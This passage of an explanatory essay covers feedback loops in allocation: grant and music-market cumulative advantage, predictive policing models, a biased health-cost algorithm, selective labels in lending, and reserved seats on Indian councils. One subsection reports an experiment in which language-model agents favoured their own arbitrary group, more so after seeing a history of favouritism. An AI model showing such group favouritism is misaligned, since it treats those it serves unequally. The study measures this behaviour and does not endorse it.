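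A song's quality is the same in every world, so differences between its results across worlds come from chance and from people following each other. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

*Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, used false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. The false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. An early lead can therefore keep a mediocre song ahead of a slightly better one for as long as such an experiment lasts. These experiments were too short to show whether the lead would grow, hold or slowly shrink over a longer period, since urns with γ just below 1 also take a very long time to even out.

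### What the results imply for γ

The grant studies measure how one award changes an individual's chances, while γ describes how a group's share changes. If two groups are equally good, γ can be calculated from the individual chances. Suppose each group has 100 applicants near the funding line, and 55 from group A and 45 from group B win an early grant. At the Dutch rates, A later wins 0.26 × 55 + 0.10 × 45 = 18.8 mid-career grants, and B wins 17.2. A's share falls from 55 to 52.2 per cent. Its excess over an even split shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.2, so γ is about 0.44.

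In general, if a fraction p of applicants win the early grant, winners have a chance w of winning later and losers a chance l, then near an even split

$$\gamma = \frac{p\,(w-l)}{p\,w+(1-p)\,l}.$$

| Comparison | Later success, winners and losers | γ if half win early | γ if a fifth win early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch grants, near the line | 26% and 10% | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Six funders, near the line | 20% and 18% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
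| Six funders, all applicants | 26% and 15% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Mistaking correlation for cause would give the last row, which makes the feedback at the six funders look five or six times as strong as it is. Every figure in the table is still far below 1, so a group's accidental lead would fade within two or three rounds.

For individuals, the advantage is long-lasting. Dutch applicants who narrowly won are still pulling ahead in euros after eight years, and they more often become professors. But the advantage weakens if only the latest grant counts. If the Dutch rates applied once more, the original winners would have a 14.2 per cent chance in the following competition and the original losers 11.6 per cent. The advantage would last longer if reviewers kept giving credit for the first grant throughout a career.

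The website experiments give more direct evidence about γ. In the share model, a project with twice another's early success gets 2^γ times as much in the next round. In these experiments, doubling the gift less than doubled later success, so γ was again below 1. The American near misses who stayed in the system had caught up in funding after five years, which implies a γ near zero for them.

None of these experiments found a lead that would grow without limit, but they don't rule one out. Each grant study measures the effect of a single award to someone near the funding cutoff, and a scientist's fifth large grant might help more than the first, for example by paying for a permanent staff of grant writers. The evidence from prizes and websites suggests that further success brings smaller gains, as defenders of history-based rules expect, but none of these studies measured the effect of a fifth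 large grant.

### From individuals to groups

The arithmetic is also incomplete because it assumes that a grant helps only the person who holds it. On that assumption, γ can't exceed 1, however large the benefit. Even if losers never won again, each group's later grants would be proportional to its earlier ones, so γ would equal 1.

A group may also benefit from its members' awards because winners hire, recommend and advise people they know, and reviewers may come to expect more of applicants who resemble past winners. Suppose that every early grant leads to 0.2 extra mid-career grants for other members of the holder's group. At the Dutch rates, with half of applicants winning early, γ rises from 0.44 to 0.64. A constant spillover like this can't push γ above 1, because some later grants go to people whose chances don't depend on earlier winners. A lead grows only if the spillover gets stronger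 as winners accumulate, or if one group's success damages the other's reputation. The model of college admissions is an extreme case, since the whole bonus goes to whichever group is ahead.

The studies of grants, prizes and songs did not measure spillovers between people. *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation* argues that individual feedback adds to racial gaps in American science funding, and cites the Dutch result in support. Its argument also relies on a lasting disadvantage, which is that non-white scientists, it says, must put more time and energy into getting funded at every career stage. Weak feedback enlarges a gap that has a continuing cause. If some bias gives A a lead of five percentage points in every round, the lead grows to about nine points and stays there when γ = 0.44, but only to 5.3 points when γ = 0.05. In both cases, most of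 the gap would close if the bias stopped.

#### Language models in two arbitrary groups

One experiment measures how favour spreads to other members of a group, though its subjects are AI agents. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) split eight copies of a language model into two groups of four with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and received a log of the allocations that involved it. Chen then tested each agent with single decisions and measured favouritism as the points it gave its own group minus the points it gave the other. The main runs covered fifteen OpenAI models, and a smaller set of tests covered three of Anthropic's Claude models.

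Chen separated the effect of the group's name from the effect of shared history. To measure the effect of the name, Chen showed agents which group each candidate belonged to but gave them no log. The history effect was the extra favouritism that appeared when agents had the log as well. In one version of the task, agents could keep any points they didn't give away, and in the other they could keep none.

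| Model | Name alone, giving free | Name alone, giving costly | Added by history, giving free | Added by history, giving costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When giving was free, the name alone produced strong favouritism in most models, and history added little because favouritism was already near the top of the scale. In the twelve models where the name had a large effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once giving had a cost. History then mattered more than the name in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. Its effect grew with the number of rounds and then levelled off, which in GPT-5.6 Terra happened after only two rounds.

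Agents who had watched their group favour its own members also favoured a newcomer with the same group name, whom they had never dealt with. GPT-4.1 mini agents favoured the newcomer by about 3.5 points when giving was costly. The grant studies leave out this kind of spillover.

Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones and found that favouritism depended on what the agents had read. When everyone in the log split points evenly, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points. When the agent's own group had favoured the other group, every model did the same. GPT-6 Astra almost always split points evenly in live play, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a log in which both groups favoured themselves. So a rule or custom that treats the groups evenly in early rounds may prevent favouritism in later ones, at least among these agents.

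The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, but the nine stronger OpenAI models showed it under every wording.

Favouritism also does not always create a gap between groups. If all eight agents give eight points to their own side and two to the other, each group receives 4 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 40 points, the same as with even splits. Chen also ran a version with three groups that started rich, middling and poor. Over ten rounds, the poor group gained more than the rich one in 11 of the 15 models. Rich agents favoured their own group less than poor agents did (by 1.2 points compared with 5.5 in GPT-4.1). When Chen hid the wealth figures, both this difference and the redistribution towards the poor disappeared.

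## Whether the record measures the group or the earlier allocation

The case for rewarding past results is much weaker when the earlier allocation produced the record. A grant helps a laboratory write papers, and those papers exist even if another laboratory would have written as many with the same money. But a police patrol can lengthen a district's crime record without any change in crime, because officers log offences that nobody would otherwise have reported. If the police then send patrols wherever the record is longest, they are partly responding to where they patrolled before. Records of health-care spending have a similar problem, because hospitals spend money only on patients who reach them.

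### One officer and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer picks a district at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of incidents in each district's log. The officer finds an incident with probability λ_A when visiting A and λ_B when visiting B, and adds any incident found to that district's log. The other district's log stays the same. Ideally, each district's share of patrols would equal its share of crime.

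If the crime rates are equal, the log is a Pólya urn that does not change on days when the officer finds nothing. A's long-run share of patrols is therefore random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting log. If the log starts with 60 incidents in A and 20 in B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more, A will usually end up with 65 to 85 per cent of patrols, although it has only half the crime.

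Even a slight difference in rates makes the outcome more extreme. If the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B should get 52.4 per cent of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it gets all of them. A day of patrols in B adds slightly more to the log than a day in A, so B's share tends to grow, as the more productive group's share does under proportional allocation.

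The long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive, though. If the log keeps every incident and starts with a long, even record, it has to grow more than ten-billion-fold before B gets 90 per cent of patrols. If the officer uses only last year's incidents, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by about 10 per cent a year, and B reaches 90 per cent in about 23 years. Commercial systems are closer to the second case because they give recent incidents more weight. They also favour high-ranked places more strongly than the urn does. PredPol, one of the best-known systems, directs officers to the highest-ranked places instead of dividing patrols in proportion.

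Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on drug-crime data from Oakland, California, compiled by Kristian Lum and William Isaac for an earlier study. The log held 609 incidents for the busiest region and 7 for a region chosen at random, a ratio of 87 to one. Estimates of actual drug use put the ratio at about 1.6 to one, so the busiest region should get 61 per cent of patrols. In a simulation of 1,000 days, where each incident had a 1 per cent daily chance of dropping out of the log, that region's share of patrols reached 100 per cent.

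#### What residents' reports change

Residents also report crimes, and they do so wherever the officer happens to be. Let $w_r$ be the weight of their reports in the log and $w_d = 1 - w_r$ the weight of the officer's own discoveries. If both track the true crime rates, and B has more crime, A's long-run share of patrols is

$$x = \tfrac12\left(1+\kappa-\sqrt{(1+\kappa)^2-4c\kappa}\right), \qquad \kappa=\frac{w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}{w_d(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)},$$

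where c is A's share of all crime. The number κ (kappa) is large when reports dominate the log or when the two districts have similar crime rates.

| Weight on residents' reports | A's share of patrols, crime rates 10% and 11% | A's share of patrols, crime rates 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 17.7% |
| 100% (correct share) | 47.6% | 25.0% |

Even a small weight on reports keeps A from losing all its patrols. But the error stays large when the districts really differ, and Ensign and colleagues point out that this is when a prediction would be useful.

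For many crimes, the officer's discoveries are a small part of the log. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80 per cent of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6 per cent from police on the scene. With proportions like these, A would get about 24 per cent of patrols in the last column instead of 25. But drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so a log of drug arrests depends heavily on where officers looked.

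#### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the log by throwing away some of the officer's discoveries. If the officer spends a share s of days in A, the police keep each incident found in A with probability 1 − s and each incident found in B with probability s. The expected additions per day are then

$$s\,\lambda_A\,(1-s) \text{ for A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-s)\,\lambda_B\,s \text{ for B},$$

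and their ratio is λ_A to λ_B whatever s is.

Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, at crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent. They find 90 incidents in A and 11 in B, so A appears to have 89 per cent of the crime. If the police count only a tenth of A's incidents and nine tenths of B's, the totals are 9 and 9.9, which is the correct ratio of 10 to 11. Dividing each district's incidents by the number of days the officer spent there gives the same ratio. Residents' reports don't need this adjustment, because they don't depend on the patrols.

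The correction also works on PredPol without any change to the software, since it only filters the incoming incidents. In year-long simulations, PredPol's split of patrols varied greatly from run to run, and even including many reports from residents didn't prevent this. With the filter, the split fluctuated around the correct value.

But if the officer never goes to B, there are no incidents from B to keep. The correction also assumes that a day's patrol uncovers the same fraction of crime everywhere. If officers in A log minor offences that officers in B ignore, and so find something on 20 per cent of days instead of 10, the corrected log settles at 20 to 11. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail when reports and discoveries don't track the true crime rate.

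### Simulated patrols in Baltimore

The urn model doesn't compare prediction software with another method, but a police force that gave up the software would still have to decide where to send its patrols. The usual alternative is *hot-spot policing*, which maps where recent crimes were densest and sends officers there. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using crime records from Baltimore.

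The researchers simulated 300 days from 1 January 2019 with PredPol and two versions of hot-spot policing, one using a month of records and the other a year. An officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had a 75 per cent chance between them, and so on. Each day's detected crimes went into the records used to assign the next day's patrols. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and whether residents reported 40 per cent of crimes or none. They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times.

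On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In most settings it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods, both in their average share of police and in that share relative to crime. Hot-spot policing with a month of records, which is closest to actual practice, was the least accurate method in six settings and the most uneven between neighbourhoods in all eight.

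PredPol's lead may not last, because hot-spot policing with a year of records was the most accurate method in six settings on the final day. Most of the inequalities also grew faster under PredPol, although the racial gap in average police share grew fastest under hot-spot policing with a month of records. The table counts the settings in which each inequality grew.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of records | Hot spots, one year of records |
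|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Between races, police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Between races, average police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the records included. With aggravated assaults only, PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and the places it most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. These shifts also explain some of the shrinking gaps in the results behind the table. When a racial gap narrowed, patrols were moving away from the group that started with more, and a longer simulation might have shown the gap reopening in the opposite direction.

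"Over-policed" here means that a neighbourhood's share of police exceeded its share of recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues had to treat Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes and assign every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. The simulation can therefore show how each method adds to a bias, but not how much bias the records already contained.

To find what drives the growth, *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated a city and varied how many incidents the police discovered inside and outside the predicted hot spots, in 105 combinations. The average difference in over-policing between districts rose from 0.7 to 21.5 per cent. The discovery rate outside the hot spots explained 69 per cent of the variation, compared with about 5 per cent for the rate inside. A police force that wants to limit the feedback should therefore focus on learning about crime in the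 places it doesn't patrol.

### Real patrols and what they did to the record

None of these simulations includes the possibility that patrols prevent crime. If patrols do prevent crime, the feedback may reverse, because fewer crimes are recorded where the police go and the next patrols move elsewhere.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found both effects in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. Officers received maps marked with 500-by-500-foot boxes to patrol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for the predictions, which changed the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare the boxes shown on officers' maps with boxes that the system had picked but officers never saw.

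Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, or roughly 30 per cent, and didn't move to the surrounding area. But calls about gunshots, one of PredPol's own inputs, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, an increase as large as the average for such boxes. Recorded traffic incidents also appeared to rise, and these usually enter the record only when an officer sees them. A system that predicts burglary may therefore correct itself, while one that predicts offences found by officers would reinforce itself. Jabri also found that arrests for serious violent crime fell among White people in and around the boxes but not among Black people, so a patrol that reduces crime can still widen a racial gap.

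#### Arrests in Los Angeles

The best-known field test is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports its effect on arrests. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had no other duties. The map came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from the public.

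The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the analyst drew the boxes and days when the algorithm did. In the Southwest division, for example, 66 per cent of the people arrested were Black on the analyst's days and 67 per cent on the algorithm's. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm drew them, but recorded crime there roughly doubled too.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst and algorithm | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst and algorithm |
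|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 and 61 | 14.9 and 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 and 57 | 7.0 and 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 and 208 | 10.3 and 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did not produce biased arrests under these conditions. Their study is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the racial mix of arrests much worse than the analysts' maps did, but it is weak evidence about feedback, for several reasons.

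The analysts may have had biases of their own, so equal results could mean that both maps were equally skewed. Both maps also presumably relied on the division's crime records. If patrols gradually distorted those records, the distortion would affect the maps on both kinds of day, and comparing the days couldn't reveal it.

Dividing arrests by recorded crimes doesn't solve the problem either. The ratio stays the same whether both numbers double because the algorithm is better at finding places with more crime or because extra patrols lead officers to record more offences and make more arrests. Brantingham and colleagues note that arrests are an imperfect guide to stops and searches, and that their analysis can't tell whether arrests were biased in the first place. They are more pessimistic about systems that would use arrests or discretionary offences as data.

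### Victims who do not report

If a police force uses only victims' reports, its record no longer depends on where it patrols, but it does depend on who calls the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, measured the result in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, based on a 2014 survey that asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had reported it. The proportion of victims who reported ranged from 13 per cent in one district to 33 per cent in others.

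In the district of Usaquén, 18 per cent of residents had been victims of crime in the previous half-year, and 13 per cent of those victims had reported it. In Kennedy, 13 per cent had been victims, and 28 per cent of them had reported it. The police would therefore hear from 2.3 per cent of residents in Usaquén and 3.6 per cent in Kennedy, although Usaquén had more crime per person.

The researchers simulated six years of crime and used a model like PredPol's to pick the 50 worst one-kilometre squares. When the model used only reported crimes, Usaquén got a fifth of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy got 26 per cent too many. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A much simpler model, which averaged past crimes in each square, made similar errors. The simulation contains no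 feedback from patrols, so these errors come entirely from the reports.

In the Bogotá simulation, Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because it scales up the predictions for every square in a district by the same factor. A better correction needs a reporting rate for each square. The city had nearly 900 squares, since the 50 hot spots covered 5.7 per cent of it. A survey of 10,000 people would reach about 11 residents in each square, of whom one or two would have been victims, too few to estimate its reporting rate reliably.

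It is also hard to guess which groups report less crime. American research reviewed by Akpinar and colleagues found the highest reporting rate, 44 per cent, for assaults in which both the offender and the victim were Black. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas to find suspicious records without a survey. A city can use this comparison to decide where to investigate, but the paper warns that an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime.

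### Spending as a measure of need

In policing, a long record brings attention that residents may not want. With benefits, a short record can cost people help that they need.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software predicts how much a patient's care will cost, and hospitals treat a high predicted cost as a sign that the patient needs more care. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost entered the programme automatically.

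At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The scores were equal because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Comparing average spending alone would not have shown this, because it was higher for Black patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for White patients. But Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for White patients, so spending per illness was about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

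Nothing was wrong with the software as a predictor of cost, so a test of its accuracy would not have revealed the bias. The remedy was to predict something else. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicts a combination of cost and chronic illness, which cut the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. (The study looked at existing scores and did not follow patients through repeated rounds, so it does not show whether the gap was growing.)

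The US government used a similar substitute for need when it paid Covid-19 relief to hospitals according to their past revenue. Suppose two hospitals treat the same number of Covid patients, but one had twice the past revenue because more of its patients had good insurance. If relief is proportional to past revenue, that hospital receives twice as much relief.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank has a more severe problem than a hospital because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, while a hospital has some record of every patient. These *selective labels* make it hard even to check whether a rule is fair.

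Equal opportunity, for example, requires the bank to approve the same fraction of creditworthy applicants in each group. If the bank counts only people it approved, that fraction is 100 per cent in both groups, however many creditworthy applicants it rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a bank measuring fairness this way will always find a gap of zero between the groups.

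The bank could instead predict how the rejected applicants would have done and include the predictions in its figures. This introduces a different error. If the bank wants to compare the share of creditworthy people in groups A and B, then

$$\text{apparent gap} = \text{true gap} + r_A\varepsilon_A - r_B\varepsilon_B,$$

where r is the fraction of a group that the bank rejects and ε (epsilon) is the average error of its predictions for those people. Suppose 70 per cent of both groups are creditworthy, and the bank rejects 20 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B. If its predictions for rejected people are 10 percentage points too low in both groups, A appears to be 68 per cent creditworthy and B 64. The prediction error is the same in both groups, but it creates a gap of four points because the bank rejects more of B.

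Valdrighi and colleagues keep the true gap below a limit by requiring the apparent gap and the error term each to stay below half that limit. The bank can't observe the error term, so it estimates this term from accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If people with short credit histories make up 30 per cent of rejections but only 5 per cent of past acceptances, each accepted person with a short history counts six times.

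This works badly when the weights are very large, and fails if the bank has never accepted a certain kind of applicant. The method, called SELLF, therefore penalises policies that lead to large weights, which pushes the bank to accept some applicants it is unsure about.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in simulations of lending, bail and places on a school preparation course. The table shows the average true gap between the groups in equal opportunity for lending, in decision accuracy for bail, and in the share of qualified people for the school course.

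| Method | Lending | Bail | School course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores fairness | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Checks fairness among accepted people only | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Checks fairness with everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In lending, the usual fairness method had almost no effect, and SELLF did as well as a method given information that is unavailable in practice. With SELLF, the lender's initial 1,000 units of money grew to 1,246 on average, compared with 1,625 when it ignored fairness, so its average gain was about 60 per cent smaller. In the school simulation, no method reached the target of 0.05, because admissions had little influence on how many people in each group were qualified.

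Loans that a bank makes partly to learn may also harm borrowers. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* assumes that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. An applicant with a 50 per cent chance of repaying would therefore lose 37.5 points on average from such a loan.

### Which remedies need an independent measure of need

Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, so a distorted record can't affect it. The same is true of a lottery open to every applicant, and of a credit rule once people have agreed what each group is entitled to. But a lottery with a quality threshold is affected by any distortion in whatever the council uses to set the threshold.

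Some remedies use knowledge of the earlier allocation instead of a measure of need. The correction by Ensign and colleagues uses the patrol schedule, which the police already have, and SELLF uses each past applicant's chance of being accepted. Both can undo the effect of looking in some places more than others, but they don't help if the record means different things in different groups, as it does when victims in one district report crimes half as often as those in another, or when a hospital spends less on one group than on equally sick patients in another.

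Other remedies can't work without an independent measure. A need-first rule requires knowing who is worst off, and a lender or regulator who steers the gap between groups needs to know how large it is. Equal opportunity requires knowing who is qualified, including among the people who were turned away. A need-first rule that used the software from the health-care study would have passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

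| Remedy | Information it uses | Independent measure of need? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, open lottery | Applicants and awards | No |
| Credit rule | Past awards and agreed entitlements | Only if entitlements depend on need |
| Discounting incidents found on patrol | Patrol schedule | No, if patrols find the same fraction of crime everywhere |
| Accepting some uncertain applicants | Each applicant's chance of acceptance | No, if the outcome means the same in every group |
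| Equal opportunity | Who is qualified | Yes, unless the decision-maker accepts some uncertain applicants |
| Need-first rule, steering the condition gap | Each group's actual condition | Yes |

An independent measure has to come from outside the allocation, which is hard to achieve. A count of chronic illnesses is better than a count of dollars, but it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed, and the Black patients in the study saw doctors in outpatient clinics less often. Obermeyer and colleagues also used laboratory results and blood pressure, which don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. But these exist only for patients who have been tested, so a hospital that wanted to know the need in its area would have to examine a random sample of residents, including people who had never been its patients.

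## Whether a temporary correction lasts

After a council has measured and closed the gap between two groups, it has to decide whether it can stop correcting. In the share model, the answer depends only on γ. Real feedback can be weak for a very poor or very rich group and strong for one in between, and then the answer depends on the size of the correction as well as how long it lasted.

### Three shapes of feedback

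A curve on a graph can show a group's condition in the next generation (vertical axis) for each possible condition in this one (horizontal axis). On the diagonal line, the two are equal and nothing changes. The group's condition improves wherever the curve lies above the diagonal and gets worse wherever it lies below.

If both groups follow the same curve and it crosses the diagonal only once, from above, both end up at the crossing. The gap closes even without a correction, and a temporary correction only makes it close sooner.

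An S-shaped curve can cross the diagonal three times. The outer two crossings are stable, and the middle one is a threshold: a group that starts below it sinks to the poor state, and a group that starts above it rises to the rich one. A one-time correction therefore lasts if it lifts a poor group above the threshold. Otherwise the group falls back to the poor state.

The group that is ahead may also follow a higher curve than the other, as with the bonus ε in the college admissions model. A correction can hold the groups level, but the gap returns after it ends. A gap also returns if one group has a lasting disadvantage that doesn't depend on which group is ahead, so its return alone doesn't prove that the group that is ahead gets a bonus.

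### Wealth across generations

Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, in *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations*, built a model of university admissions that can produce either of the first two shapes. Talent has the same distribution in every group, but average wealth differs. A test score mixes talent and wealth, because richer families can pay for preparation. The university also values both, since rich students pay full fees and may donate later. It estimates each applicant's value from the score and the group's average wealth, and admits everyone above a bar τ. A group's average wealth in the next generation, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the fraction of the group that got in:

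$$\mu_{t+1}=\Phi\big(K\,[(1-\alpha)\mu_t-\tau]\big).$$

Here μ is average wealth, α is the weight the university puts on talent, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. K is larger when the test is a poor guide to what the university wants.

The table shows two of the paper's examples. In both, the university puts 90 per cent of the weight on wealth, but the bar, the test and the spread of talent differ.

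| Generation | One stable state: poorer and richer group | Two stable states: poorer and richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 and 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.49 and 0.78 | 0.39 and 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.72 | 0.21 and 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.65 and 0.69 | 0.04 and 0.93 |
| Long run | 0.68 and 0.68 | 0.00 and 0.98 |

The dividing line in the right-hand example is at about 0.61, between the two starting points. The test there measures almost only talent, so the university can't tell which applicants are rich and relies on their group's average instead. A test that reflected wealth more would help. If it weighted talent and wealth in the same proportions as the university does, both groups would end at 0.47. It would be better for the university to stop selecting for wealth (α = 1), in which case the formula gives both groups the same average after one generation.

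Lowering the bar can also rescue the poorer group, even if the university later raises it again. With a bar of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the group that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.609 after one generation, just short of the dividing line. If the university restored the old bar then, the group would slowly fall back. After a second generation at the lower bar, the group reaches 0.79, and it then rises to 0.98 even with the old bar restored.

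#### One large payment or many small ones

A government could instead give money to a group already stuck in the poor state. A regular payment has to exceed the most the group can lose from one generation to the next, which Acharya and colleagues call Δ. In the example, Δ is 0.20.

| Payment per generation | Generations needed | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | never escapes | no limit |
| 0.21 | 16 | 3.36 |
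| 0.30 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |

With payments of 0.19, the group's wealth stalls at 0.07, and the group loses that too when the payments stop. Payments of 0.21 work, but most of each one disappears before the next generation, so in total they cost more than five times as much as a single large payment.

Small payments can still be the better choice for a government that cares little about the future. Acharya and colleagues give the government a weight λ on saving money, a weight 1 − λ on reaching the dividing line quickly, and a discount factor ρ for each generation's delay. One large payment is best whenever ρ ≥ λ. If λ is 0.8, payments just above Δ are better in this example when ρ is below about 0.54, because later generations then bear most of the cost and the government gives them little weight. To choose the payments, the government needs at least rough values for Δ and the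 dividing line, which nobody has for a real population.

The university in this model admits everyone above the bar, so helping one group takes nothing from the other. Acharya and colleagues also simulated a version with a fixed number of places and no minimum bar. When there were places for 10 to 90 per cent of the population, 14 to 30 per cent of the settings they tried produced a lasting gap. They didn't test payments in that version.

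### A hiring rule meant to fall out of use

Hu and Chen propose a correction that needs no end date. In their model, education costs a worker more if the worker's group has a poor reputation, meaning few of its members do well in skilled jobs. Suppose the wage makes five years of training worthwhile for a worker of median ability in group W, but only four for an equally able worker in group B. A firm that requires everyone to have five years then hires half of W and less than half of B. B's reputation stays poor, so the next generation of B workers faces the same high costs.

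Hu and Chen's parity rule for temporary jobs makes firms accept four years from group B. The people hired from the two groups are then equally able, though those from B are at first less likely to be fully qualified. As B's reputation improves, training costs less for its next generation, and the standards for the two groups converge. Hu and Chen prove that under this rule the process has only one stable state, in which the groups are equal.

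Once the groups are equal, a firm that ignored the rule would still hire equal fractions of each. But the proof that this equality is stable assumes the rule still applies. If the rule were repealed and a recession later hurt group B more, the groups might become unequal again, because the model without the rule can also settle into unequal states. It is therefore safer to conclude that the rule can stay in place at no cost than that a government can repeal it without risk.

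### Reserved seats on Indian councils

India's village councils provide something close to an experiment on temporary corrections. Since 1993, India's constitution has reserved at least a third of village council head posts for women. The reservations rotate, so a post that only women could contest at one election is often open to everyone at the next. Researchers can compare open posts that were previously reserved with open posts that weren't.

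*Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) studied West Bengal, where a rule based on serial numbers made the choice of councils effectively random. The table compares its results with those from three other states.

| State | Open posts won by women, no earlier reservation | After earlier reservation |
|---|---|---|
| West Bengal | about 10% | about 13% after one, 17% after two |
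| Jharkhand | 3.3% | 17% |
| Rajasthan | 9–12% | between 3 points lower and 1 point higher |
| Uttar Pradesh | 15–19% | 1 to 4 points higher |

The West Bengal result looks like a push past a threshold, since one reservation made no clear difference and two did. Voters' opinions followed the same pattern. According to J-PAL's *Perceptions of Female Leaders in India*, a summary by the research network that published the study's data, villagers rated the first woman to hold a reserved post worse than heads elsewhere, but rated women in posts reserved for the second time no worse. Beaman and colleagues also played villagers a recorded speech by an imaginary leader. Men in villages that had never had a reservation thought the leader less effective when the voice was a woman's, but men in villages with a reservation did not.

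The evidence for a dividing line is thin. After adjusting for district, two reservations raised women's chances by about eight percentage points, with a margin of error about as large. The study also covers only the first open election after two reservations, so it can't show whether the gain lasted.

In Jharkhand, a single reservation was enough to improve women's chances at the next election. *Contemporaneous and Lasting effects of Electoral Gender Quotas* (Motghare, 2022) compared the state's 2010 and 2015 elections. Much of the gain may have come from incumbent women winning re-election. Among women who were not incumbents, the chance of winning rose only from 2.5 to 5 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for other features of the council. If incumbency is the explanation, the gain may disappear when those women retire. *Do Electoral Quotas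 Work after They Are Withdrawn?* (Bhavnani, 2009) similarly found that women were about five times as likely to win a seat on Mumbai's city council if it had been reserved at the previous election. Bhavnani suggested that reservations had introduced women who could win again and had shown parties that women can win.

#### When the husband answers the phone

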